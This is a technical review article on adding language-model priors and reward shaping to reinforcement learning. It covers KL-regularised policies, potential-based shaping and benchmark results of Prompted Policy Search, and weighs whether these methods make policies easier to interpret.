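# Semantic priors in reinforcement learning and whether they make policies easier to interpret

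## Reinforcement learning, semantic priors and what it means to understand a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent picks an action and receives a reward, a number that scores what happened. Nobody tells it which action would have been right. Over thousands or millions of attempts, a learning algorithm shifts the agent's behaviour towards choices that bring more reward. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human Go players, and engineers use the method to control robots and manage computer networks.

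Many researchers now add a second source of knowledge, language, usually through a large language model (a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict text). They hope for agents that learn faster and that people can understand. Whether people can understand these agents depends on what "understand" means and on where in the learning process language is used.

### The basic terms, in a maze

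Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definitions. A state describes the agent's situation as a set of features. A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. It gives either one fixed action, π(s) = a, or a probability for each action, π(a|s). The return is the total reward over one run of the task, and the aim of learning is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

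*Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava, Colas and colleagues, 2024) uses mazes that illustrate these terms. Each maze is a seven-by-seven grid. The state is the cell the agent is in, and the actions are moves north, south, east and west. The reward is the inverse of the number of steps to the goal, so a 12-step run earns 1/12 and a 24-step run earns 1/24. The simplest policy is a table listing one move for each of the 49 cells.

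One common way to fill in such a table is Q-learning. The algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s, which makes 196 numbers for this maze. After every move from s to a new cell s′ with reward r, it corrects one of them:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the value of the best move available from the new cell. The learning rate α sets how much of this difference each update removes, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When the estimates settle, the policy is to take the move with the highest Q in each cell.

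Srivastava and colleagues also coloured some of the cells. Red marks a cell where the best move is south, and blue marks one where the best moves are north and then east. A table of coordinates doesn't record colour, so the agent has to learn the next maze from scratch. Red still means south there, so a person who had noticed the pattern could reuse it.

### Why a policy learned from reward is hard to read

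A table of 49 moves is easy to read. But when the state is a camera image or a game screen, there are too many states for a table, so researchers use a neural network instead. The learning algorithm adjusts the network's parameters only to increase the return, and nothing requires any parameter to represent something that people have a word for. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) points out that total reward also gives only limited insight into how an agent behaves.

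A network of 3.5 million parameters, trained to find cheese in mazes, shows how hard it is to understand a policy. During training the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) moved it elsewhere, and the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Training returns could hardly have revealed this, since both behaviours earned reward while the cheese was in the corner. The researchers could predict which way the agent would go 82.4% of the time from three distances measured in each maze, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". They also found 11 channels, out of 128 at one layer, whose activity follows the position of the cheese. Changing a single value in one of these channels often redirected the agent. But moving the real cheese steered the agent more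 reliably than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also guide it towards the cheese.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went further in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspecting by hand all 96 channels of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They identified 59 channels that hold the planned paths of the boxes and the player. Erasing what those channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. They understood the mechanism well enough to adjust it so that an agent trained on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 one, though 21 channels remained unlabelled. Neural policies can therefore be interpreted in principle, but researchers have to recover the meaning afterwards, one network at a time, and so far only in part.

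### Where meaning can enter

A semantic prior is knowledge of what things mean, usually carried by language, that shapes a policy before or alongside learning from reward. For example, an agent that knows keys open doors does not need to try a key on every wall. This knowledge can come from the text a language model has read, or from the agent's own experience once something has put that experience into words. A rule like "red means south" comes from experience, since no book contains it.

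The idea is older than large language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) reviewed a decade of attempts. It separated tasks that require language, such as following instructions, from tasks where language merely helps. One program from 2012 drew on the manual of the strategy game Civilization II while planning its opening moves. Another, from 2018, attached descriptions such as "an enemy who chases you" to the figures in a simple game. Most of this work relied on small vocabularies and sentences generated from templates. Luketina and colleagues hoped that language models would supply common sense when needed, for instance by completing "to open the door, I need to..." with "turn the handle". They mainly expected faster learning and better transfer to new tasks, and mentioned readability for humans only in passing.

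Today there are six main places where semantics can enter:

- The description of the state. Text can describe the situation to the agent, a practice that Madureira and Schlangen (2020), in *An Overview of Natural Language State Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed, and language models now also design the functions that turn raw observations into state features, as *LLM-Explorer* (2025) notes.
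- The reward. A language model can write the code of the reward function from a description of the task, or score the agent's behaviour itself; Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, give examples of both.
- A prior over actions. In the coloured maze, a language model receives the rule "Upon observing RED, take SOUTH" together with the current state and returns a probability for each move, and the learner leans towards the likelier ones.
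- The procedure that searches for a policy. Zhou, Grover and colleagues (2025), in *Prompted Policy Search*, have a language model look at earlier policies and their returns and propose the next one.
- The form of the policy. A designer can restrict the policy to rules or programs over concepts that people already use, as *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) does for scheduling problems, and this needs no language model at all.
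- The text an agent writes before acting. Where the language model itself chooses the actions, it can first write out a reasoning trace, and reward then shapes the trace and the action together.

The choice matters for transparency because it determines what remains after training. When a language model writes the reward or runs the search, the resulting policy may contain only numbers. A policy written as a program over named concepts keeps those names. A reasoning trace accompanies every action, but it may be unrelated to how the action was chosen.

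### The claim and its three parts

Zhou and colleagues conclude that their results show the potential of combining semantics and numerics for "transparent, generalizable, and human-aligned" reinforcement learning. Schoepp and colleagues similarly write that combining language and vision-language models with reinforcement learning improves data efficiency, generalization and interpretability. But in their table of 34 methods, they credit 15 with better generalization, 7 with closer alignment to humans and only 2 with better interpretability. The other 32 did not necessarily fail to improve interpretability, and perhaps few of the teams checked. Still, the counts suggest that researchers have tested the claim about interpretability much less than the claim about generalization.

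The three adjectives make three separate claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Transparency means people understand the agent better than they would without the semantics. Evidence of this has to come from the policy itself, from people who try to use it, or from experiments on the explanations, since even high returns cannot establish it.

Generalization means that what the agent learned remains useful when the task changes, for example when the walls of the maze move but the colours keep their meaning. It is the easiest of the three to measure, because return on the new task is a fair metric.

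Alignment means that the agent does what people wanted in cases where the reward did not specify it. For example, the cheese-seeking network's reward did not distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner", and the designers meant the first. A semantic prior helps here if it makes the agent more likely to pursue the intended goal.

The policies in Prompted Policy Search are tables or linear formulas with at most about 100 parameters. The policy for CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, has ten, and a person could look through ten numbers whatever algorithm had produced them. If such a policy is easy to read, the reason may be its small size and simple form rather than the use of language to find it. Only a comparison with policies of the same form, found without language, can show how much language contributed to transparency.

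### Four things that "interpretable" can mean

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas and that any claim to it must specify which one it refers to. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) still finds no clear definition of the term for policies, and Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers and found no agreement even on how to classify the methods. For agents that involve language, four meanings need to be distinguished.

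In one sense, a policy is understandable if it is short enough to read. Lipton's strict test is whether a person could work through every step of the calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. A deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can fail this test and be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Ringer and Tokio (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, likewise require a policy to be compact as well as explicit. *Scheduling That Speaks* caps the depth of its programs at four, partly because people struggle with large ones. *DiPRL* (2026), which also learns policies as programs, lists whether its programs are easier to interpret as a question for future work.

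Understanding a policy can also mean being able to predict its behaviour. Researchers now mostly call this simulatability, although Lipton used the term for working through the model's calculation. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes two tests. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the output and an explanation, and predict the output for a changed input. The study measured accuracy before and after people saw the explanations, to isolate the explanations' effect. People's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them in the counterfactual test.

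A third meaning is that the agent's explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing people find it. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model made the prediction. They add that people cannot assess faithfulness by inspecting the explanation, because anyone who could would already understand the model. They expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, so they want faithfulness measured by degree. Lipton describes a reinforcement learning agent whose verbal explanations came from a second model, which had learned to imitate the remarks of human players. These explanations might sound right and still misdescribe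 the agent's decisions. For an agent that states its reasons, the practical question is whether a different reason would have caused a different action. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness as separate qualities, each with its own tests.

Researchers disagree about how prediction and faithfulness relate. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) relays the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness, in which a human or a language model does the predicting. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes simulatability as a shift from internal faithfulness towards usefulness. The invented agents below show why the second view seems safer.

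The last meaning of understanding a policy is having a readable record of how it was produced. In Prompted Policy Search, the language model justifies each parameter change by citing trends in past returns. It is not involved in choosing actions once the policy runs, so its justifications are about the search for parameters.

A policy can be easy to read but hard to predict. Suppose several agents in the coloured maze are equally quick to reach the exit. One runs on three lines of code: if feature 17 is above 0.3 go south, otherwise if feature 4 is negative go east, otherwise go north. Anybody can read that in ten seconds. But feature 17 is a number that another network computes from a camera image, so a visitor looking down at the maze can't predict what the agent will do next.

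A second agent is a network with three million weights. It goes south on red cells and otherwise keeps to the left-hand wall. After watching ten runs, the visitor can predict nearly every move, although nobody can interpret the weights.

A text generator added to that network could print "going south, because the exit is to the south" at each red cell. The visitor could then predict the next move perfectly by reading the direction. The reason sounds sensible but is false, because the network responds to the colour and holds no information about the exit. If someone moves the exit to the north, the visitor will expect the agent to turn round, but it will keep heading south at every red cell. A printout of all the network's multiplications would be a faithful account but useless to the visitor.

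Suppose a language model tuned the network over 400 rounds and left a note after each one, such as "raising weight 12 shortened the run by three steps, so raise it again". An auditor could follow the whole search using these notes and still not know why the agent turns east in the third row.

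## What theory predicts when a language prior is added to a learner

Mathematical results cover two of the ways to add language to a learner, through the prior over actions and through the reward. They give good reason to expect faster learning, but little reason to expect a policy that people can interpret.

### Pulling a policy towards a prior

Let p(a|s) be the probability that a language model assigns to action a in state s. A designer can combine this prior with the learner's value estimates Q(s, a) by favoring actions with high estimated value and penalizing departures from the prior.

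The usual charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Imagine an observer who expects the agent to act as the language model suggests. Unlikely actions surprise this observer more than likely ones, and the standard measure of surprise is minus the logarithm of the expected probability. The KL divergence is how much more surprised the observer is, on average, than someone who knows the agent's actual probabilities. It is zero if the policy matches the prior, and it grows as the policy puts more weight on actions that the prior makes unlikely. In symbols, summing over the actions:

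KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(a|s) log [ π(a|s) / p(a|s) ]

The learner then looks for the policy that maximises

Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) − α KL(π ‖ p)

Here α is the price of departing from the prior. (It is unrelated to the learning rate in Q-learning, which by custom has the same letter.)

The solution takes only a few lines, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. The probabilities must add up to one, so the policy can only raise one at the expense of another. At the best policy no such trade helps, which means that the gain from a little more probability is the same number c for every action:

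Q(s, a) − α [ log π(a|s) − log p(a|s) + 1 ] = c

Rearranging gives log π(a|s) = log p(a|s) + Q(s, a)/α + a constant. Taking exponentials, and dividing by the total Z(s) so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the main result:

π(a|s) = p(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Z(s)

This optimum is unique. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that any other policy's objective value is lower by exactly α times that policy's KL divergence from the optimum.

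Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting probability of each possibility by how well it fits the evidence, then rescales. Here p is the starting belief about which action is right, and exp(Q/α) is the evidence. A smaller α means stronger evidence, so dividing α by four has the same effect as receiving the same evidence four times. Korbak and colleagues were writing about fine-tuning language models, where the choice is a whole text. Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, derive the same formula for single actions in a given state.

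The evidence in this reading is a convention, because Korbak and colleagues define the probability that an option is optimal as the exponential of its reward. They also concede that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on settings such as α.

### A worked example

For example, a maze junction might have three exits. The language model gives south a probability of 0.7, east 0.2 and north 0.1. The learner has found that south has a value of 1, east 2 and north 0, so the best move is east, although the language model gives south the highest probability.

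With α = 1, we multiply each action's prior probability by e raised to that action's value. This gives 0.7 × 2.72 = 1.90 for south, 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48 for east and 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 for north. Dividing each by their total, 3.48, gives the second row of the table. The other rows repeat the calculation with a smaller α, and with the values of south and east made equal.

| | South | East | North |
|---|---|---|---|
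| Prior | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Values 1, 2, 0 and α = 1 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Values 1, 2, 0 and α = 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Values 2, 2, 0 and α = 1 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Values 2, 2, 0 and α = 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

When east is better, reward overrides the prior once α falls below about 0.80. In general, an action becomes more probable than the action with the highest prior probability when its advantage in value exceeds α times the logarithm of the ratio of their prior probabilities.

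When south and east are equally good, the prior sets their relative probability, so south stays 3.5 times as likely as east however small α becomes. Without the prior, every way of dividing the probability between them would earn the same reward, and the learner could end up with any of them. Dymetman proves that, as α approaches zero, the policy given by the formula converges to one of these, the prior restricted to the best actions.

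The formula also shows why a good prior speeds up early learning. A learner with no experience usually starts with equal value estimates, and the formula then returns the prior. Suppose reward comes only after ten correct moves in a row, with four options for each move. An agent that moves at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. If a prior gives the correct move a probability of 0.7 at every step, the agent succeeds about once in 35 attempts. But if the prior gives it 0.1, the agent succeeds once in ten billion attempts, far less often than with no prior.

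A roughly correct prior can still harm learning if it is too confident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested a prior whose average action achieved 60% of the best possible performance, and varied only the spread of its actions around that average. As the spread shrank towards zero, the KL penalty grew sharply, training became unstable and returns fell. That prior came from demonstrations, but a language model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer could cause the same problems.

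An action with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever its value. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the prior gives every action some probability, the best policy does too. Practical shortcuts can lose this guarantee. Yan and colleagues ask the language model for k suggestions and choose among them with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α). They prove that this matches the formula as k grows without limit, but they used k = 5 in training. At the junction above, five independent suggestions would leave out east about a third of the time, and the agent then could not go east however valuable it was.

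The effect of a given α also depends on the task. Dymetman calculates this effect for rewards that depend only on success or failure. For the ideal policy to succeed 90% of the time, α must be about 0.23 if the prior alone succeeds 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it succeeds 50% of the time.

### The Q-learning version

Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, build the prior into Q-learning. A language model receives an instruction from a person and a description of the situation, and its answers become a prior over actions. Leaving out the learning rate, the update after a move from s to s′ is:

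a′ = the action with the highest Q(s′, a) + λ log p(a|s′)

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, a′)

The agent uses the same sum to choose the actions it takes, apart from occasional random ones for exploration. The logarithm affects which next action the update uses, but it is never added to the stored value, so Q still estimates reward alone.

This rule is closely related to the KL objective. The negative KL divergence equals the expected log-prior plus the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. Without the entropy term, the best policy always takes the action with the highest Q + λ log p, which is also the most likely action under the KL formula when α = λ. At the junction, λ = 0.25 gives scores of 0.91 for south and 1.60 for east, so the agent goes east. With λ = 1, the scores are 0.64 and 0.39, so the agent goes south even if its value estimates are accurate.

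Hu and Sadigh used λ = 0.25 in a small cooperative game, and in the card game Hanabi they reduced λ as training went on. They wanted the agent to choose, among equally good conventions, one that its human partner expects.

The logarithm makes the rule sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. In Hanabi, Hu and Sadigh asked a language model whether to play certain cards after a hint about other cards. It gave a 4% probability of "yes" for one unhinted card and less than 0.01% for others. If these probabilities were used directly as a prior with λ = 0.25, the difference between them, an accident of wording, would count as much as about 1.5 points of reward. They therefore reduced each answer to yes or no before building the prior.

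### Why the objective does not favour readable policies

The only property of a policy that affects the KL objective or the Q-learning rule is the probability it gives to each action. Neither has a term for the policy's length, form or vocabulary, or for whether an agent's stated reasons are its real ones. A three-line program and a network with three million weights score the same if they choose the same actions, so optimisation does not favour the program.

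The KL penalty is by definition the extra surprise of an observer who expects the agent to follow the prior. If people's expectations resemble the language model's, a policy close to the prior should be easier for them to predict, especially where several actions are equally good. This is probably the best theoretical argument that a language prior helps people understand an agent, but it concerns only simulatability, and it weakens as reward moves the policy away from the prior. In the example with α = 0.25, the agent goes east 94% of the time, while the observer expects 20%.

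A designer who wants a readable policy has to restrict the policy class. Dymetman shows that optimising within a restricted class amounts to finding its member with the smallest KL divergence from the ideal policy. That member can lose much of what the prior contributed. In Dymetman's toy example, a policy writes strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and earns a reward when the first and last symbols match. Nine strings earn the reward, and the ideal policy produces all nine in proportion to the prior. The restricted policy chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it cannot use the first symbol when choosing the last. With α = 0.2 it produced 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases, and with α = 0.1 it produced 000 alone in 97%. The six rewarded strings other than 000, 111 and 222 make up about 49% of the ideal policy's output but were almost absent from the restricted policy's.

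Dymetman writes about language models, but decision trees and short programs are restricted classes too. A prior might therefore have less influence on the choice between equally good actions in the policies that people find easiest to read. For small α, Dymetman saw a similar collapse during training even when the class contained the ideal policy, so the restriction is not the only cause.

### Hints added to the reward

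A language model can also guide a learner by adding to its reward, for instance with a bonus for picking up a key. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* which added rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged.

Klassen's (2016) lecture on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows how a hint can backfire. A cyclist on a row of positions loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at the goal. If the designer adds a 3-point bonus for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back loses 1. Each round trip then earns 1 point, so without discounting the cyclist does best by going back and forth forever and never reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had run into this problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point.

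The remedy is to give each state a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it is, and to add only the change in potential to the reward for a move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem of Ng and colleagues states that every policy that is optimal with these hints is also optimal without them, and the reverse. The proof rests on a cancellation. Over a run of T steps, the discounted hints add up to

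γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In an endless task with bounded potentials, discounting shrinks the first term to nothing. In a task that ends, designers can remove it by setting the potential of every final state to zero. What remains is −Φ(s_0), which depends only on where the run started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays as it was. For the cyclist, if the potential rises by 3 at each position, moving back costs the 3 points that moving forward earned.

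Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates: for any hint without this form, in some task no policy that is optimal with the hint is optimal without it. A bonus of λ log p(a|s) added to the reward does not have this form because it depends on the action taken, not only on a difference between states.

Safe hints give a learner a head start. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these hints makes the same updates as one that gets no hints but starts with the potentials as its Q-values. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the best return obtainable from each state, since it would leave almost nothing to learn. A language model that can judge how close a situation is to success could approximate this potential.

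But such hints leave the set of optimal policies unchanged, so they cannot by themselves make an optimal policy more readable. They also don't break ties between equally good policies, as a prior over actions does, because they shift both returns by the same constant.

### Where the assumptions of the shaping theorem fail

In practice, hints can still affect which policy a learner ends up with, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that policy to be more readable.

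One cause is limited training. The theorem describes optimal policies, but it does not determine how a learner behaves in finite time, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Most trained agents do not reach an optimal policy, so their policies can still reflect the hints. When several policies are optimal, the hints can also affect which one the learner finds first.

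Wiewiora's equivalence holds for tables of values, but Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it for nonlinear function approximation, where a neural network estimates the values. With hints, the network has to fit Q − Φ instead of Q, which may be easier or harder, and its errors can favour different actions.

Many hints also lack the required form. Bahrpeyma points out that when a language model writes a complete reward function to replace the original, the guarantee does not apply unless someone separately proves a link between the two. Converting arbitrary hints into potentials is also difficult. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a published conversion method that later researchers showed could change the optimal policy. Those researchers proposed shrinking the hints to zero by the end of training.

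A language model may also revise its potentials while the agent is learning. The hints still cancel if each one uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new potential for the state it enters. They no longer cancel if a programmer later updates only one of those two potentials in the stored experience.

Even a fixed potential can reward the wrong behavior at the end of a run. Suppose a language model assigns a high potential to every cell near the exit, including a pit that ends the run. Unless the designer resets the pit's potential to zero, the agent gets a bonus for falling in.

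## Benchmark comparisons of policies written by language models

A language model can advise a learning algorithm, or it can replace the algorithm by writing a policy, observing the return it earns and then writing a better one. The theory of priors and shaping doesn't cover this second arrangement, so the evidence comes from benchmarks, the standard tasks on which researchers compare methods by return. Benchmarks directly measure how well such a method learns, but they bear on transparency only indirectly, through the kind of policy the method produces.

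### How Prompted Policy Search works

Prompted Policy Search (ProPS), the method of Zhou and colleagues, repeats four steps 400 times:

1. The language model reads its instructions and a list of all the parameters tried so far, with the return each set earned.
2. It writes a new set of parameters and a reason for choosing them.
3. An ordinary program runs the policy with these parameters for 20 episodes (complete runs of the task) and averages the returns.
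4. The program adds the parameters and their average return to the list.

The finished policy then runs without the language model.

Mountain Car shows what the parameters do. A car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill on the right, so it has to rock back and forth. In the continuous version of the task, the policy has three parameters and computes the force on the car:

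force = position × p₀ + velocity × p₁ + p₂

Negative velocities and forces point left. Suppose the model proposes the parameters 0, 6 and 0, where the second parameter multiplies the car's velocity. When the car rolls left at a velocity of −0.05, the force is −0.05 × 6 = −0.3. When it rolls right at 0.05, the force is 0.3. The policy always pushes the way the car is already moving, so each swing goes higher. With 0, −6 and 0, it would oppose every movement, and the car would settle at the bottom. Reaching the flag on the hill earns 100 points, and each step subtracts a tenth of the force squared, or 0.009 points for a force of 0.3. Each parameter can be any value from −6.0 to 6.0 with one decimal place, which allows about 1.8 million policies. The model tries 400 of them.

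The method has two versions. In plain ProPS, the prompt presents the problem as maximizing a mathematical function, and the model receives only numbers. In ProPS+, the prompt also describes the task in words, including what each number in the state means, how the policy turns parameters into actions and what earns reward. Comparing the two versions therefore measures the effect of the description.

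Even the prompt for the numerical version includes roughly what the best possible return is, a figure that standard learning algorithms don't receive. It also includes an instruction to explore more widely if the model's own results are far below that return.

ProPS grew out of work on a table-tennis robot. In *SAS-Prompt*, Ben Amor, Graesser and colleagues (2025) had a language model tune eight numbers, each scaling the speed of one of the robot's motors. Instead of writing a reward function, a person states the aim in words, such as hitting the ball as far right as possible. The model summarises earlier shots in a table, picks the ones closest to the aim, analyses what each number seems to do, and proposes new values. Ben Amor and colleagues ran 20 simulated experiments of 30 rounds for each of three aims, and the landing point moved slowly towards the target.

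They also tested whether a language model can search when the numbers have no meaning. The model had to find the lowest point of a mathematical function, seeing only the function's value at each point it proposed. They shifted the lowest point away from its textbook location so that the model couldn't recall the answer from memory. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro beat four conventional methods in three of four cases. Zhou and colleagues extended the test to 20 cases, and the same model won 12. It did badly in some of the larger ones, ending at 191 on a function of 16 variables where Adam, a standard gradient method, reached 74. Language models can therefore do some numerical search without semantics, at least with few variables.

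### Returns on 15 tasks

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 15 tasks. Eleven came from Gymnasium, a public library of test environments. The baselines were seven standard reinforcement learning algorithms, such as TRPO and PPO, which improve a policy through many small adjustments. Each method ran for ten trials of 8,000 episodes per task.

The table gives the average best return for nine of the tasks. The last column gives the results for OpenAI-ES, an evolution strategy, which tries random variations on a policy and moves towards the ones that score best.

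| Task | Best standard algorithm | ProPS | ProPS+ | OpenAI-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 465 | 478 | 500 | 498 |
| Mountain Car (continuous) | 86.7 | 87.2 | 89.2 | −0.2 |
| Pong | 2.29 | 2.80 | 2.99 | 2.29 |
| Maze | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.97 | −2.22 |
| Nim | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Swimmer | 53 | 219 | 227 | 350 |
| Hopper | 717 | 284 | 356 | 1,009 |
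| Walker | 519 | 147 | 127 | 939 |

ProPS+ matched or beat all the standard algorithms on 8 of the 15 tasks, counting a tie on the maze. Plain ProPS beat them all on 7 tasks, so most of the advantage over them doesn't depend on telling the model what the task is.

Adding the description raised the average score on 11 tasks, lowered it on three and left one unchanged. Most of these changes were small compared with the differences between trials of the same method. Only two were clearly larger, a gain in Nim and a loss in Frozen Lake.

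In this version of Nim, two players take turns removing one, two or three sticks from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last stick loses. The agent moves first against a perfect opponent and can win by always leaving nine, five or one. A model that knows the rules can work out or recall this strategy, then write the right move for each pile size. With a description of the game, the score rose from 0.33 to 0.97, where 1 means winning every game. OpenAI-ES reached 1.00 without knowing the rules, so the task can be solved without semantics, which here made up for a weakness in the language model's numerical search.

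Frozen Lake is a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with holes in it, where the agent often slides sideways instead of moving in the direction it chose. Next to a hole, the safest choice is often to head directly away from it, because a sideways slide then can't end in the hole. The ProPS+ prompt included the fact that the ice was slippery, but GPT-4o wrote a policy that moves the agent toward the goal as if every move succeeded. That policy scored 0.19, while plain ProPS scored 0.57 with a more cautious policy it had found from the returns alone.

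The Frozen Lake result did not replicate with another model. In *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization*, Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito (2026) reran both versions on ten of the tasks with a much smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, and half as many episodes. The Frozen Lake score was 0.24 without the description and 0.90 with it. The description improved the score on every task except CartPole. This is better evidence for the value of semantics than the original experiment, but it also shows that the effect on a task can depend on the model.

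Wording seems to matter less. Zhou and colleagues tried three rephrased descriptions of Mountain Car and got average scores of 99, 99 and 77, with only three trials each. They found the model more sensitive to the order of the information in the prompt.

All these scores are the best return seen at any point in training, so lucky evaluations inflate them. For example, a Frozen Lake policy that succeeds 70% of the time will succeed in at least 18 of 20 episodes in about one of every 28 evaluations. After 100 evaluations of such policies, the best score will almost certainly be 0.90 or higher. Luck inflates the baselines' scores too, so the rankings may still be right. The best score also doesn't show how erratic the search is. In trials by Abu Hara and colleagues, ProPS+ reached a best score of 99 on continuous Mountain Car but averaged 18 over all of training.

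### How much the expert hints give away

Zhou and colleagues also added hints from human experts to the ProPS+ prompt on six tasks. The average score rose on all six, but some of the hints contain most of the answer.

The Mountain Car hint states that the force should be proportional to the car's velocity, have the same sign, and not be too high. In the formula above, this means setting p₀ and p₂ to zero and making p₁ positive, which leaves one number to find. With the full hint, every trial reached the maximum reward. Without either the sentence about proportion or the one about sign, only half did. Without the warning about high forces, 90% did.

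In Cliff Walking, the agent crosses a slippery grid beside a cliff, and the policy is a table with one move per square. The hint states the move for every square the agent can act from and includes the numbers of the squares and moves. GPT-4o often produced an optimal policy on its first attempt. When the researchers kept the directions but removed the numbers, the average score fell to −114.6, worse than the −96.4 with no hint. This experiment mainly measures how well the model can copy a policy from sentences into a table.

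The hints for robots are closer to ordinary advice. For Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, the hint covers leaning, pushing off and coordinating the legs. It raised the average from 127 to 205, and removing the part about coordination lowered it to 144. Even with the full hint, Walker scored far below the best standard algorithm's 519.

The hints show that people can influence the search in plain language, which is hard to do with a standard algorithm. They are weaker evidence that the model can find a policy nobody has described to it.

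### The same kinds of policy, found without language

A search that doesn't use language can also find small, readable policies like those of ProPS. *Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Linear Policy Networks* compares three evolution strategies with three gradient-based algorithms, using the same linear policies for both groups. The evolution strategies found good linear policies on many common benchmarks. The gradient-based algorithms needed much larger networks, and on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the linear policies beat even those. The evolution strategies trained for up to ten times as many steps, so the study doesn't show that they learn from less experience.

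ProPS's use of linear policies also complicates the comparison with standard algorithms. For the main results, Zhou and colleagues took their baselines from Stable-Baselines3, a public code library, with its recommended or default settings. The library's default policies are neural networks with hidden layers, and Zhou and colleagues do not report restricting them to linear ones. If the baselines used those defaults, ProPS differed from them in both policy form and search method. On Swimmer, where ProPS scored 219 and the best baseline 53, part of the gap may come from the linear form.

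In an appendix experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave ProPS and three standard algorithms the same small neural network for Swimmer. ProPS averaged 150, compared with 72 for the best of the others, so the form of the policy can't explain the whole gap on that task. But ProPS did worse with the network than with the linear formula, and the experiment did not include an evolution strategy.

The results against evolution strategies are mixed. ProPS+ leads or ties on 8 of the 15 tasks, but OpenAI-ES is far ahead on Frozen Lake, Hopper and Walker. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that ProPS is generally the better optimiser.

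On continuous Mountain Car, OpenAI-ES scored about zero, the same return a car gets by standing still. An algorithm that never reaches the flag gets no signal that a higher return is possible, whereas the language model's prompt includes the best return, around 100. Zhou and colleagues report no trials without this figure, so it is unknown how much it contributed to the language model's success.

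*JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer* (Debnath and Roy Choudhury, 2026) compared methods on CartPole with linear policies and equal budgets. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples policies at random and shifts its sampling toward the best ones, scored the maximum of 500 in all five runs. ProPS with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, averaged 103, and random search averaged 61.

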